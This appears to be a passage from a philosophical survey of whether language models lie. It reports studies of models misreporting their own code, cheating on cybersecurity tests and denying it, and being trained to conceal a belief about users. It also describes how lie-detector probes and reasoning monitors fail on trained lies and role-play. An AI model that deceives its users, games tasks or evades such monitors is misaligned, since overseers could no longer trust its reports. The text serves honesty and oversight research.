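A lie can be a true statement under this definition. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. Ibbieta still lied. His statement was true, but it wasn't *truthful*, meaning that he didn't believe it.

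People can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went out with him last night. So honesty takes more than avoiding lies. It also depends on how someone behaves over time. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) gives the example of Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. He thinks neither "honest" nor "dishonest" quite describes her.

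Several philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated on an exam and tells the dean that he hasn't. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him. He denies cheating only because the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. Carson thinks this is plainly a lie, because the student vouches for something he believes is false. Carson also counts a statement as a lie if the speaker thinks it is probably false, or simply doesn't believe it, which makes his definition easier to apply to degrees of belief.

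### Which attitude has to match the words

On the usual account, which John Searle defended, an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes what she asserts. *Straight talk* (Eriksson 2009) discusses problem cases for such accounts, in which people are wrong about their own minds. Michael wrongly thinks he likes cherries. When he tells someone that cherries are yummy, he seems sincere. Sara likes vanilla ice cream without realising it. To get into an ice-cream factory and stop production, she tells the guards that she loves vanilla. She seems insincere, even though she does like it.

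Because people can be wrong about their own beliefs, D. H. Mellor proposed that they speak sincerely when they say what they believe they believe. Michael Ridge also accounted for people being wrong about what their words express. For example, Elvis mistakenly thinks "sorry" expresses shame. He has offended Priscilla and feels ashamed but not regretful, so he says it. On Ridge's account he is sincere, because he believes he has the state of mind that he believes the word expresses. Andreas Stokke focuses on conscious belief. According to the review of his book *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that someone who says what she consciously disbelieves is insincere, even if her unconscious beliefs partly support it.

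If any of these philosophers is right, an alief can't make the visitor on the Skywalk insincere, because she consciously believes that the glass is safe and knows that she believes it. In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) argues that less conscious states can matter to sincerity too. He imagines someone who firmly believes that a friend should get a golden bathtub for her birthday, but would be ashamed to admit it. This person says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and thinks of it as just one suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that the remark expresses the hidden belief, and that its sincerity depends on that belief.

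His argument covers only remarks that fit both attitudes equally well, and he says it wouldn't work for a speaker who believes the opposite of what she says. The hidden state in his example is also a belief, whereas an alief, on Gendler's account, doesn't involve taking anything to be true, so it is hard to see how an assertion could express one.

Schwitzgebel's view makes it harder to count the visitor as sincere. He describes Kaipeng, a Stoic who has studied the arguments that death isn't bad and finds them compelling, but who trembles on the battlefield. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing, although Kaipeng's *judgement* is completely sincere. If the visitor's trembling counts against her full belief in the same way, she fails Searle's test for sincerity, or at least doesn't clearly pass it. The natural response is that sincerity requires only the judgement.

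Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that there are counterexamples to the simple belief account and to the main alternatives, including Mellor's. Eriksson suspects that people disagree about these cases because "sincere" has several meanings, so there may be no single right answer.

A model may count as sincere on one account and insincere on another. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.78 when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but only 0.30 when asked whether it *believes* that he did. It then says that he didn't. If both numbers are credences, the model has said something it thinks improbable, so it looks insincere on Searle's account, but its answer fits what it thinks about its own beliefs, so it looks sincere on Ridge's. A model with no beliefs about its own beliefs couldn't be sincere in Ridge's sense at all. Eriksson accepts that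 the same may be true of very young children, who don't yet understand minds, including their own.

### If token probabilities are credences

Under the normalised rule, the model's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.78. The program draws its answers at random, so about 22 in every 100 replies that answer the question will be "No". Each "No" denies a claim that is probably true according to the model's own credence. Whether these replies are lies depends on the definition of lying.

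| Definition | Intention to deceive needed? | Is the random "No" a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional: stating what one believes false, so that someone will believe it | Yes | No, since nothing suggests such an intention |
| Carson: stating a falsehood one thinks probably false, while vouching for it | No | Yes, if the model vouches for its answers |
| Roy Sorensen: asserting what one doesn't believe | No | Yes, if the answer is an assertion |
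| Jennifer Saul: saying what one believes false, without a slip of the tongue, while taking oneself to be vouching for it | No | Unclear, since the draw may be more like a slip |

Carson's broader wording requires only that a liar not believe what they say, which has an odd result. Suppose that full belief requires a credence of at least 0.9. The model then fully believes neither that Fincher directed the film nor that he didn't. Whether it answered "Yes" or "No", it would be saying something it didn't fully believe, so its only honest reply would be a hedged one, such as "probably". Requiring a hedge is reasonable in court, but most people who are 78 per cent sure who directed a film just name the director.

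The way the 22 "No" answers are produced also makes them hard to regard as lies. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, halving the temperature cuts the number of "No" answers from 22 to about 7 in every 100 without changing the network. A person doesn't become more or less honest through a change that leaves her beliefs and intentions alone. Someone who answered questions by rolling a die would be reckless because she chose to roll it. The network doesn't choose how the program draws tokens, so any recklessness belongs to whoever set the temperature.

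Slips of the tongue seem a better comparison, though not an exact one. Unnsteinsson discusses people who say "Osama" when they mean "Obama". The names sound alike, and a listener can still identify the word the speaker was trying to say. In the model's case, there may be no such word. The network produced a distribution that included both answers, and we would need other evidence that the model intended one of them. The text it writes next might provide some. Eriksson notes that people who blurt out something they don't believe are often quick to correct it. A model that follows "No" with "sorry, yes, he did" behaves more like someone who has slipped than a model that goes on to invent another director does. But once "No" is in the text, it makes a consistent continuation more likely, whatever the model believes.

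The rule has a more serious problem when the falsehood is systematic. Suppose an operator instructs the model to play a mischievous character who gives wrong answers, and the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.10. The same rule now assigns the model a credence of 0.10 that Fincher directed the film, so it counts the model's usual answer, "No", as sincere and the occasional correct answer as insincere. The rule therefore classifies the random error as a possible lie and the systematic falsehood, which looks much more like lying, as honest.

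If we read any model's credence from the probabilities of its answers, its most probable answer can never go against that credence, so a model that always gave its most probable answer could not lie. Hofweber and colleagues set aside models that have learned to answer contrary to their beliefs, but those are the models we would most want to detect.

A defender could measure the credence in a separate, neutral conversation and compare it with what the model says while playing the character. This makes lying possible again, but only if the model still has that credence during the performance, just as an actor goes on believing that he isn't Hamlet. There is some evidence for this stability, since GPT-4o's token probabilities in one prompt helped to predict when it would decline to answer in another. But the defender is now treating the credence as something that persists while the token probabilities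 change, so the token probabilities can only be evidence of it.

### If they are aliefs

If token probabilities are aliefs, they can't show whether a model is lying. A probability of 0.78 on "Yes" would mean that the question triggers a tendency to answer "Yes", much as the drop makes the visitor lean back from the edge. If the model outputs "No", the answer goes against that tendency. To tell whether it also goes against a belief, we would need to know whether the model has one. The same is true if it outputs "Yes", because an answer can match the tendency and still be a lie, just as the man selling tickets lied without showing any fear.

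On this view, a false answer could be like Gendler's remark that she would put the cash in her wallet, which she knew she had left at home. Nobody would call this a lie, because she wasn't trying to fool her friend. Defining lying as asserting what one doesn't believe is therefore risky, since it would make her remark a lie unless absent-minded remarks don't count as assertions. Saul's exception for linguistic errors doesn't quite cover the case, because Gendler's words correctly expressed her thought and the mistake was in the thought itself.

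Many of a model's false statements could be like this. The small models that lost accuracy after an irrelevant sentence about Paris might have been repeating a familiar pattern while something else in the network favoured the right answer. If that something was a belief, the models said what they didn't believe, but only in the way that Gendler did.

The comparison with Gendler also depends on her having the belief. We excuse her because she knew where her wallet was and would have corrected herself if her friend had looked puzzled. A model that has only aliefs has no such belief. It couldn't lie, but it couldn't make a sincere assertion either, and even its true answers would be no more honest than a reflex. So anyone who holds this view and also wants to call a model honest has to find a belief behind the token probabilities that affects what the model says, because a belief with no effect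 on the output couldn't make an assertion sincere.

### If they are neither

If token probabilities are only predictions about text, a model can still produce false sentences. Some critics call what it does *bullshit* in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because she wants to hide it. In slides for a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) lists this charge among the standard objections to treating a model's output as real communication.

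The charge of indifference to the truth fits a model that has completed only the first stage of training better than one that developers have since rewarded for true answers. It also seems odd to call a system indifferent if it can't care about anything. We wouldn't call a misprinted timetable indifferent to when the train leaves. When we call people indifferent to the truth, we are partly criticizing them, because they could and should have cared.

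Stokke's version of the idea avoids some of this difficulty. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a bullshitter lacks concern for the question under discussion. Someone who says only true things can be bullshitting if she doesn't care whether they answer the question. On this view, a base model that responds to a trivia question with three more trivia questions would be a better example of bullshitting than an assistant that gives a wrong but relevant answer. Stokke also allows that someone can lie and bullshit at the same time, so showing that a model is indifferent to the truth wouldn't show that it isn't lying.

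Eriksson discusses a case from Richard Moran that may come closer to text prediction. In an exam, a teacher asks a student for the causes of the American Civil War. The student repeats the account from the lectures, which played down slavery, although he isn't convinced by it. Moran thinks the student is making assertions, but sees no reason to suppose he is trying to mislead the teacher about his own beliefs. Both understand that the exam is about the lectures. A model trained to give the answers raters expect may be in a position similar to the student's. But unlike the teacher, users who ask the model who directed a film often want to know the answer, and they take the reply as more than a report of what someone would say.

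Another possibility is that the character lies and the model doesn't. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, because he doesn't mean the audience to believe it. Mallory (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a game of make-believe that the user joins. The chatbot's claims belong to the game, and people can learn from them only if they have some way of relating them to the real world. He compares this to learning from a scientific instrument or a model of a bridge. On this view, when the mischievous author says that Fincher didn't direct *Fight Club*, the lie exists only within the game.

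This is plausible when the user knows about the game. It is less reassuring when the user asks an ordinary assistant about a medicine and acts on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "acting lie", in which an actor delivers a line about his short life to make the audience think he is really dying. Being on stage doesn't excuse him, because he is trying to deceive real people. A company that trained an assistant to deny a fault in its product would be doing much the same. It would be lying to its customers through the assistant, as a person can lie to someone through a cash machine by giving false answers to its questions.

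Responsibility for the random "No" is harder to assign, because nobody at the company chose it. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy can't close this kind of responsibility gap. In his view, the chatbot itself looks like the best candidate for responsibility. We then have to either conclude that chatbots don't really speak or broaden what we mean by responsibility.

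### Whether a model can assert anything

All the definitions of lying require a statement or an assertion. If models can't make one, they can't lie, even if their token probabilities are credences. Similarly, a dog may believe there is a squirrel in the tree without being able to assert it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make the most sweeping case against the view that language models make assertions. They argue that words have literal meanings on a given occasion only because of a speaker's intentions, and that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models can't plausibly have the right kind of intentions.

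Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she said something false, which suggests that her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determined what "bat" meant. They then extend the argument to every word. Sounds and marks could mean anything, and only conventions give them a standard meaning. But conventions differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so we still need the speaker's intention to determine which conventions apply.

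One reply is that a model's words get their meanings from the people whose language it uses. We can talk about Aristotle without having met him because we rely on others who use the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this can happen with ambiguous words too. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later reports that "someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", what she has reported depends on which kind the first speaker meant. But they think we rarely use ambiguous words this way, and that people normally have to intend one meaning or the other. They also reject the reply that words get their meanings from their relations to one another.

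Short answers are a difficult case for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. When a user asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and the model says "No", the user's intentions have already settled which film and which Fincher are meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for a model that relies on an earlier prompt when they discuss the word "tall", whose meaning depends on whom we are comparing. They could still reply that "No" is a denial only given the conventions of English, and that the model doesn't intend to follow those conventions. But much of that reply depends on the premise that models lack the relevant intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that chatbots plainly answer questions, and would conclude from this that chatbots have intentions.

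The conclusion is also hard to accept. If a model's outputs are meaningless, they can't be lies, but they can't be correct answers either, so strictly speaking no model has ever told anyone the capital of France. Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to make this easier to accept by explaining why the outputs still seem meaningful and how people can gain knowledge from them.

Butlin and Viebahn set less demanding conditions in *AI assertion*. A system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. The second condition follows from their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They argue that a model with only the first stage of training fails the first condition, which fits Hofweber and colleagues' view that such a model has no beliefs.

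The condition about sanctions is the more difficult one for assistants. When a person lies, others stop trusting her, and she has reason to mind. Users can rate a model's answer badly or switch to a competitor, and developers can use the ratings in further training. It isn't obvious whether this is a sanction or a repair, like recalibrating a thermometer. Current assistants probably don't meet the condition if sanctions work only on something that has interests or can answer for what it said, but they may if it is enough that bad ratings make false answers rarer.

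In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne argue that we should take seriously the claim that today's chatbots make some genuine assertions, but that the objections are also weighty. Schlangen suggests setting aside unclear notions such as "meaning" and "understanding" and comparing how assertion works for people with how it works for machines. This would at least separate the effect on the listener from the belief of the speaker, which the word "lie" combines. A chatbot's false answer can mislead a user exactly as a person's lie does, whether or not there was a speaker who believed otherwise.

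### Moore's paradox in twelve models

One part of the practice of assertion is easy to test. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. This is Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker denies having the belief she has just conveyed. A system that understood assertion should therefore be able to identify the sentence as odd and explain why.

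*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers wrote 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentences), "but that's okay" and "but it isn't" (contradictions). They asked the models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence and to judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the "okay" sentences most often, then Moore's sentences, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences didn't make any of the model families accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

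The researchers then put Robin in a classroom where a teacher asks the students to read aloud the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because Robin is only reading the first half from the worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points more often, on average, the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than as an ordinary assertion.

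| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last sentence was not on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting all of it, and the classroom should make little difference. For most of the models, then, the judgement depended on whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them. A simple association between "I don't believe that" and something being wrong does not easily explain this, because every version of Moore's sentence contained those words.

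Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in what she was doing. For each situation, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences: that the gate was closed, that it wasn't, that she didn't know, and Moore's sentence. In separate prompts, the model started from a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should connect the two sets of ratings like this:

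P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, and so is the product, however common the situation is. A listener who hears the sentence should therefore rule that situation out.

The models were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. When asked what she would say, nearly all the models answered that she might say the gate isn't closed, in line with her belief and against her evidence. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Claude Haiku, ruled out Moore's sentence. But when the same models started from Moore's sentence, they treated this situation as a possible explanation for it. Without reasoning, the models failed to rule out between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out,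 depending on the family. With reasoning, the share rose to between 27 and 58 per cent. Twelve models were each run with and without reasoning, and only four of these 24 combinations were consistent in every situation.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Qwen and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning about the reworded sentences and the classroom. Without context, the models rejected the sentence in 70 per cent of their chains of reasoning by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. None of them worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and her beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They add that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind a judgement.

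They compare the gate case to that of someone on a skywalk who has seen the inspection results but still expects the glass to give way. She might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Gendler's visitors, however, believe the walkway is safe, so they could say "It's safe, and I know it's safe, but I'm terrified" without sounding paradoxical. Only 3 per cent of the models' chains of reasoning distinguished belief from alief or gut feeling.

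These results are little evidence of whether the models are sincere, because all the questions were about Robin, and someone can know the rules of a practice without following them. A con man understands that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and he relies on this to deceive them. A three-year-old who couldn't explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence may still be entirely sincere, at least on Searle's account. The experiment is more relevant to Ridge's account, which requires a speaker to have some idea of what her words express. Most of the models connected assertion with belief when they predicted what Robin would say, so they seem to meet part of that requirement.

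Zheng and colleagues used the models' written ratings and didn't measure token probabilities, so their experiment can't show whether those probabilities are the beliefs that a model's assertions should match. A closer test would put the model in Robin's place. After the program draws "No" as the answer to the question about Fincher, a researcher could ask the model whether it believes its own answer. If it said it didn't, it would have produced Moore's sentence in two parts. A person who did that would owe us an explanation, and "I misspoke" would be a good one.

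## What honesty tests show under each view

If a model answers that Fincher didn't direct *Fight Club*, it may be mistaken, or it may have the right answer available and give the wrong one anyway. Researchers separate these cases by asking the question in a neutral setting, where nothing in the prompt favours a false answer, and again in a setting that pressures the model to answer falsely. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times has made an error, while one that gives a wrong answer only under pressure looks dishonest. Whether it has lied depends on whether its neutral answer expressed a belief and whether it still had that belief when it answered under pressure.

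### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 30 models in *The MASK Benchmark*, using about 1,500 items. For each item, a person wrote a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The writers avoided obvious make-believe. They also avoided claims of new evidence, because these might change what a model believes instead of tempting it to contradict itself. From each prompt, the researchers then automatically generated a simple proposition with one open value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, together with the true answer (the rate was 11.4 per cent) and neutral questions.

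After collecting the reply to the pressure prompt, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another model classifies every reply by the value, if any, that the reply commits to. A claim introduced by "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a commitment, but one introduced by "some people say" does not. If the neutral replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the tested model counts as having no belief on that item. If it avoids committing itself under pressure, it counts as evasive. If it commits itself under pressure to a value that differs from its neutral one, it counts as lying.

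For this purpose, a belief is an answer that a model gives without pressure and that fits its answers to related questions. Ren and colleagues use a definition of lying that requires an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the scenarios and don't check whether the model has it. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

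In the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 per cent of items, GPT-4o on 44.5 per cent and Grok 2 on 63 per cent. None of the models shown was explicitly honest more than 46 per cent of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also had stable neutral answers more often, which may explain some of the apparent fall in honesty, since a model without a stable answer can't count as lying.

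All of these models are now old. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a project to repeat the test, says that only a few of the newer models have reported results. Scale Labs, which hosts the benchmark, says contributors wrote the prompts to trip up particular models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later model's high score could therefore mean only that those prompts no longer work on it.

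Some of the prompts also make "lie" a doubtful label. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds. In one, the model has to continue an unfinished draft that contains falsehoods, and a pure text predictor would produce more falsehoods without lying. Another kind is a request for disinformation, and Scale Labs says about half of those prompts request the falsehood outright. A model that writes a false leaflet on request doesn't mislead the person who asked for it, though the leaflet may mislead others. A third kind includes the relevant facts, so the researchers skip the neutral questions and assume the model believes what it has just read. Gottlieb and colleagues would reject that assumption, because they deny that a model can come to believe anything during a chat. No single kind accounts for most of the lies, so removing one wouldn't change the overall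 results much.

### One hundred invented answers

Suppose a model under pressure gives definite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. In 70 cases the answer matches its neutral answer, in 20 it contradicts it, and in 10 the model has no stable neutral answer. By the MASK rule, the model has lied 20 times and its honesty score is 80 per cent. If we exclude the 10 unstable cases, it has lied in 20 of 90, or about 22 per cent.

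If token probabilities are credences, it matters how strong the neutral credences were. Suppose the model gave its neutral answer a probability above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases and between 0.6 and 0.9 in the other 6. If full belief requires a credence of 0.9, the model contradicted a full belief in only 14 cases, though in all 20 it said something that was improbable by its own credences.

| What token probabilities are | Lies among the 20 contradictions | The 10 unstable items |
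|---|---|---|
| Credences that persist from the neutral setting | 14 to 20, depending on the definition | Probably middling credences |
| Aliefs | None established | Different wordings trigger different responses |
| Predictions about text, with no beliefs behind them | None | Several continuations are likely |
| Outputs of a network with beliefs deeper inside | Anywhere from none to 20 | The model may or may not have a belief |

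The top row depends on the word "persist", since most of the lies no longer count as lies if we read the credences from the pressured conversation instead. In the bottom row, the 70 matching answers could also include lies, since a model trained to deny something may deny it in both settings.

Chance also affects the count. Suppose a model says "Yes" to a question 78 per cent of the time, whatever the setting, and the program samples each answer at random. Three neutral answers will all agree with probability

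0.78³ + 0.22³ = 0.485

so the three repetitions alone would label this steady lean "no belief" about half the time. When the three do agree, the next answer will contradict them about 23 per cent of the time, even if pressure has no effect at all. MASK's indirect questions should catch some of these cases. A simple extra check would be to ask the neutral question a fourth time. If the fourth answer contradicted the first three on 5 of the 90 stable items, pressure would account for only about 15 of the 20 contradictions.

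### From a contradiction to a lie

If both answers could be responses to their settings, asking more questions in new settings doesn't resolve much. Ren and colleagues followed each of GPT-4o's replies to the pressure prompts with a query designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. Excluding evasive replies, the model's reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. A speaker who knew she was lying would behave this way, but so would a model that answers correctly whenever it isn't under pressure to do otherwise, even if nothing inside it had registered the falsehood earlier.

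A better test would show that the model relied on the truth while saying the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to train models that do this. They point out that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the reply as a "conditioned reflex". It wouldn't be lying in either case.

One of their models treats every user as female and conceals this. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes *allée*, the feminine form. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but decides to deny this, and says it has no information about their gender. MASK would miss this lie because the model denies the belief even in a neutral setting.

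The written reasoning could itself be a trained routine, so Cooney and colleagues also used questions unlike those in training. On these questions, models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it 60 per cent of the time when built on one version of Qwen and 78 per cent when built on a newer one. Gender was relevant to the questions but not always needed to answer them, so even a firm belief needn't produce 100 per cent. Another team's earlier model, trained to treat users as female, assumed they were male 23 per cent of the time. That looks more like a reflex that works only near its training examples.

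A defender of the alief view could accept the French example as a lie and still hold that token probabilities are aliefs. The belief would be whatever internal state leads the model both to choose *allée* and to conceal why. Researchers could strengthen this case by altering that state and checking whether the translation, the reasoning and the denial all changed. They could also vary whether the listener already knows the truth, since a speaker who intends to deceive has less reason to say something false to a listener who does.

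Even without special training, models also sometimes misreport what they have done. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 misreported numbers used in its own code, and the differences mattered to what the code did. This could be carelessness, but it would look more like lying if the misreports appeared only where the real numbers would show that the model had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which five models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Before calling those denials lies, we would want evidence that the models still represented their actions as cheating when they answered.

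### Lie detectors that read internal activity

Researchers who suspect that a model's beliefs underlie its token probabilities can train a detector, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90 per cent on reasoning versions.

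Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models they prompted to lie about trivia and 13 they trained to lie. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. The table compares the models trained to lie with the models they were built on, which were prompted to lie.

| Detector | What it was trained on | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
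|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during factual statements, after instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity as the model answers a question about whether it just lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | Token probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions asked after the reply | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last of these uses token probabilities directly, and it did no better than guessing on trained lies. Another language model scored 0.82 by reading the written reasoning, but this method had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

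Testing lie detectors is circular, because researchers can't tell whether a detector has caught a lie without another way to establish what the model believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical lookup table that stores a language model's replies to a huge number of questions. The table would produce the same false sentences as the model, but it would have no beliefs for a probe to find.

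Role-play causes different failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked models to answer as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it matched the character's beliefs. They chose this definition for safety, because a user sees the same falsehood either way. Under this definition, the mischievous author's "No" about Fincher would be a lie, though someone who thinks of the model as an actor might disagree.

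Their scores measure how reliably a probe ranks true answers above false ones. Perfect ranking scores 1, chance scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe gets the order backwards. In the easier test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. In the harder test, both followed the character prompt. A further test set truth against obedience. The model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but disobeys, above "[11]". These are results for Llama 3.3 70B:

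| Probe's training material | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
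| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probes in the first four rows had apparently learned a lot about obedience, which usually coincides with truth in a model trained to be honest. Some existing probes also did badly when earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one, so they may have been responding partly to token probabilities.

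The researchers designed the probe in the last row to avoid these mistakes. Its training included cases in which the model, choosing between two answers, gave the false one more than 99 per cent of the probability. The probe's success is good evidence that a network can retain information about what is true while its token probabilities strongly favour a falsehood. This is hard to reconcile with reading a model's credences from the answer it is about to give. The probe's success is weaker evidence of a hidden belief, because the researchers used only questions that the assistant normally gets right, and the probe may have found information that the model wasn't using.

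Success on the tests so far doesn't guarantee success elsewhere either. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for obedience, likelihood and a character's private beliefs, but only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that existing methods often fail on types of lie they weren't trained on, particularly when the transcript gives no sign of the lie. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection on a new set of questions in four of five models fine-tuned to answer wrongly, but the probes may have been recognising traces of the fine-tuning. *AgentDecept* (2026) distinguishes detecting factual truth from detecting deception, which depends on what an agent has observed and how the agent represents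 what it observed.

### The current use of internal monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives several reasons, including that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These changes could make the one method that did well on Cooney and colleagues' trained liars less effective.

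Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where, by their account, the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked these findings with other methods.

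Such a tool could help show that a model represented the truth at the moment it said something false, which the neutral questions in MASK can't do. We would still have to decide whether the representation was a belief. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

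### Whether trained honesty spreads

The views also make different predictions about training a model to be honest. If training changes a habit, the improvement should be mostly limited to situations like those the model practised in. If it changes a belief, or a general policy of saying what one believes, the improvement should also appear in situations that look quite different. The text-prediction view allows for broad improvement too, because training on honest answers could make an honest character more likely everywhere. Broad improvement would therefore be evidence against a simple habit, but it wouldn't show that the model had beliefs.

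*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models on simple tasks to admit their mistakes. The models then confessed more often in situations very different from the training tasks, where they had hidden objectives and strong instructions not to reveal them. We would expect less transfer from a habit tied to particular questions. But the hidden objectives came from the prompt, so the result may not extend to objectives a model acquired in training.

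Other changes look more like changes in expression. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) argues that fine-tuning for a specialised subject can make a model less honest about the limits of its knowledge without removing its awareness of them. Restoring the parts of the network that govern honest expression recovered much of the lost honesty.

Ren and colleagues tested two ways of making two Llama 2 models more honest. Telling the models to be honest and truthful raised their MASK scores by 12.2 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. Training them so that their internal activity resembled the activity that honest instructions produce raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Both methods affected a wide range of scenarios, but neither came close to eliminating the lies. Since the instruction did better than training for one model and worse for the other, we can't tell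 from the size of the improvement whether training produced anything more lasting than an instruction can.

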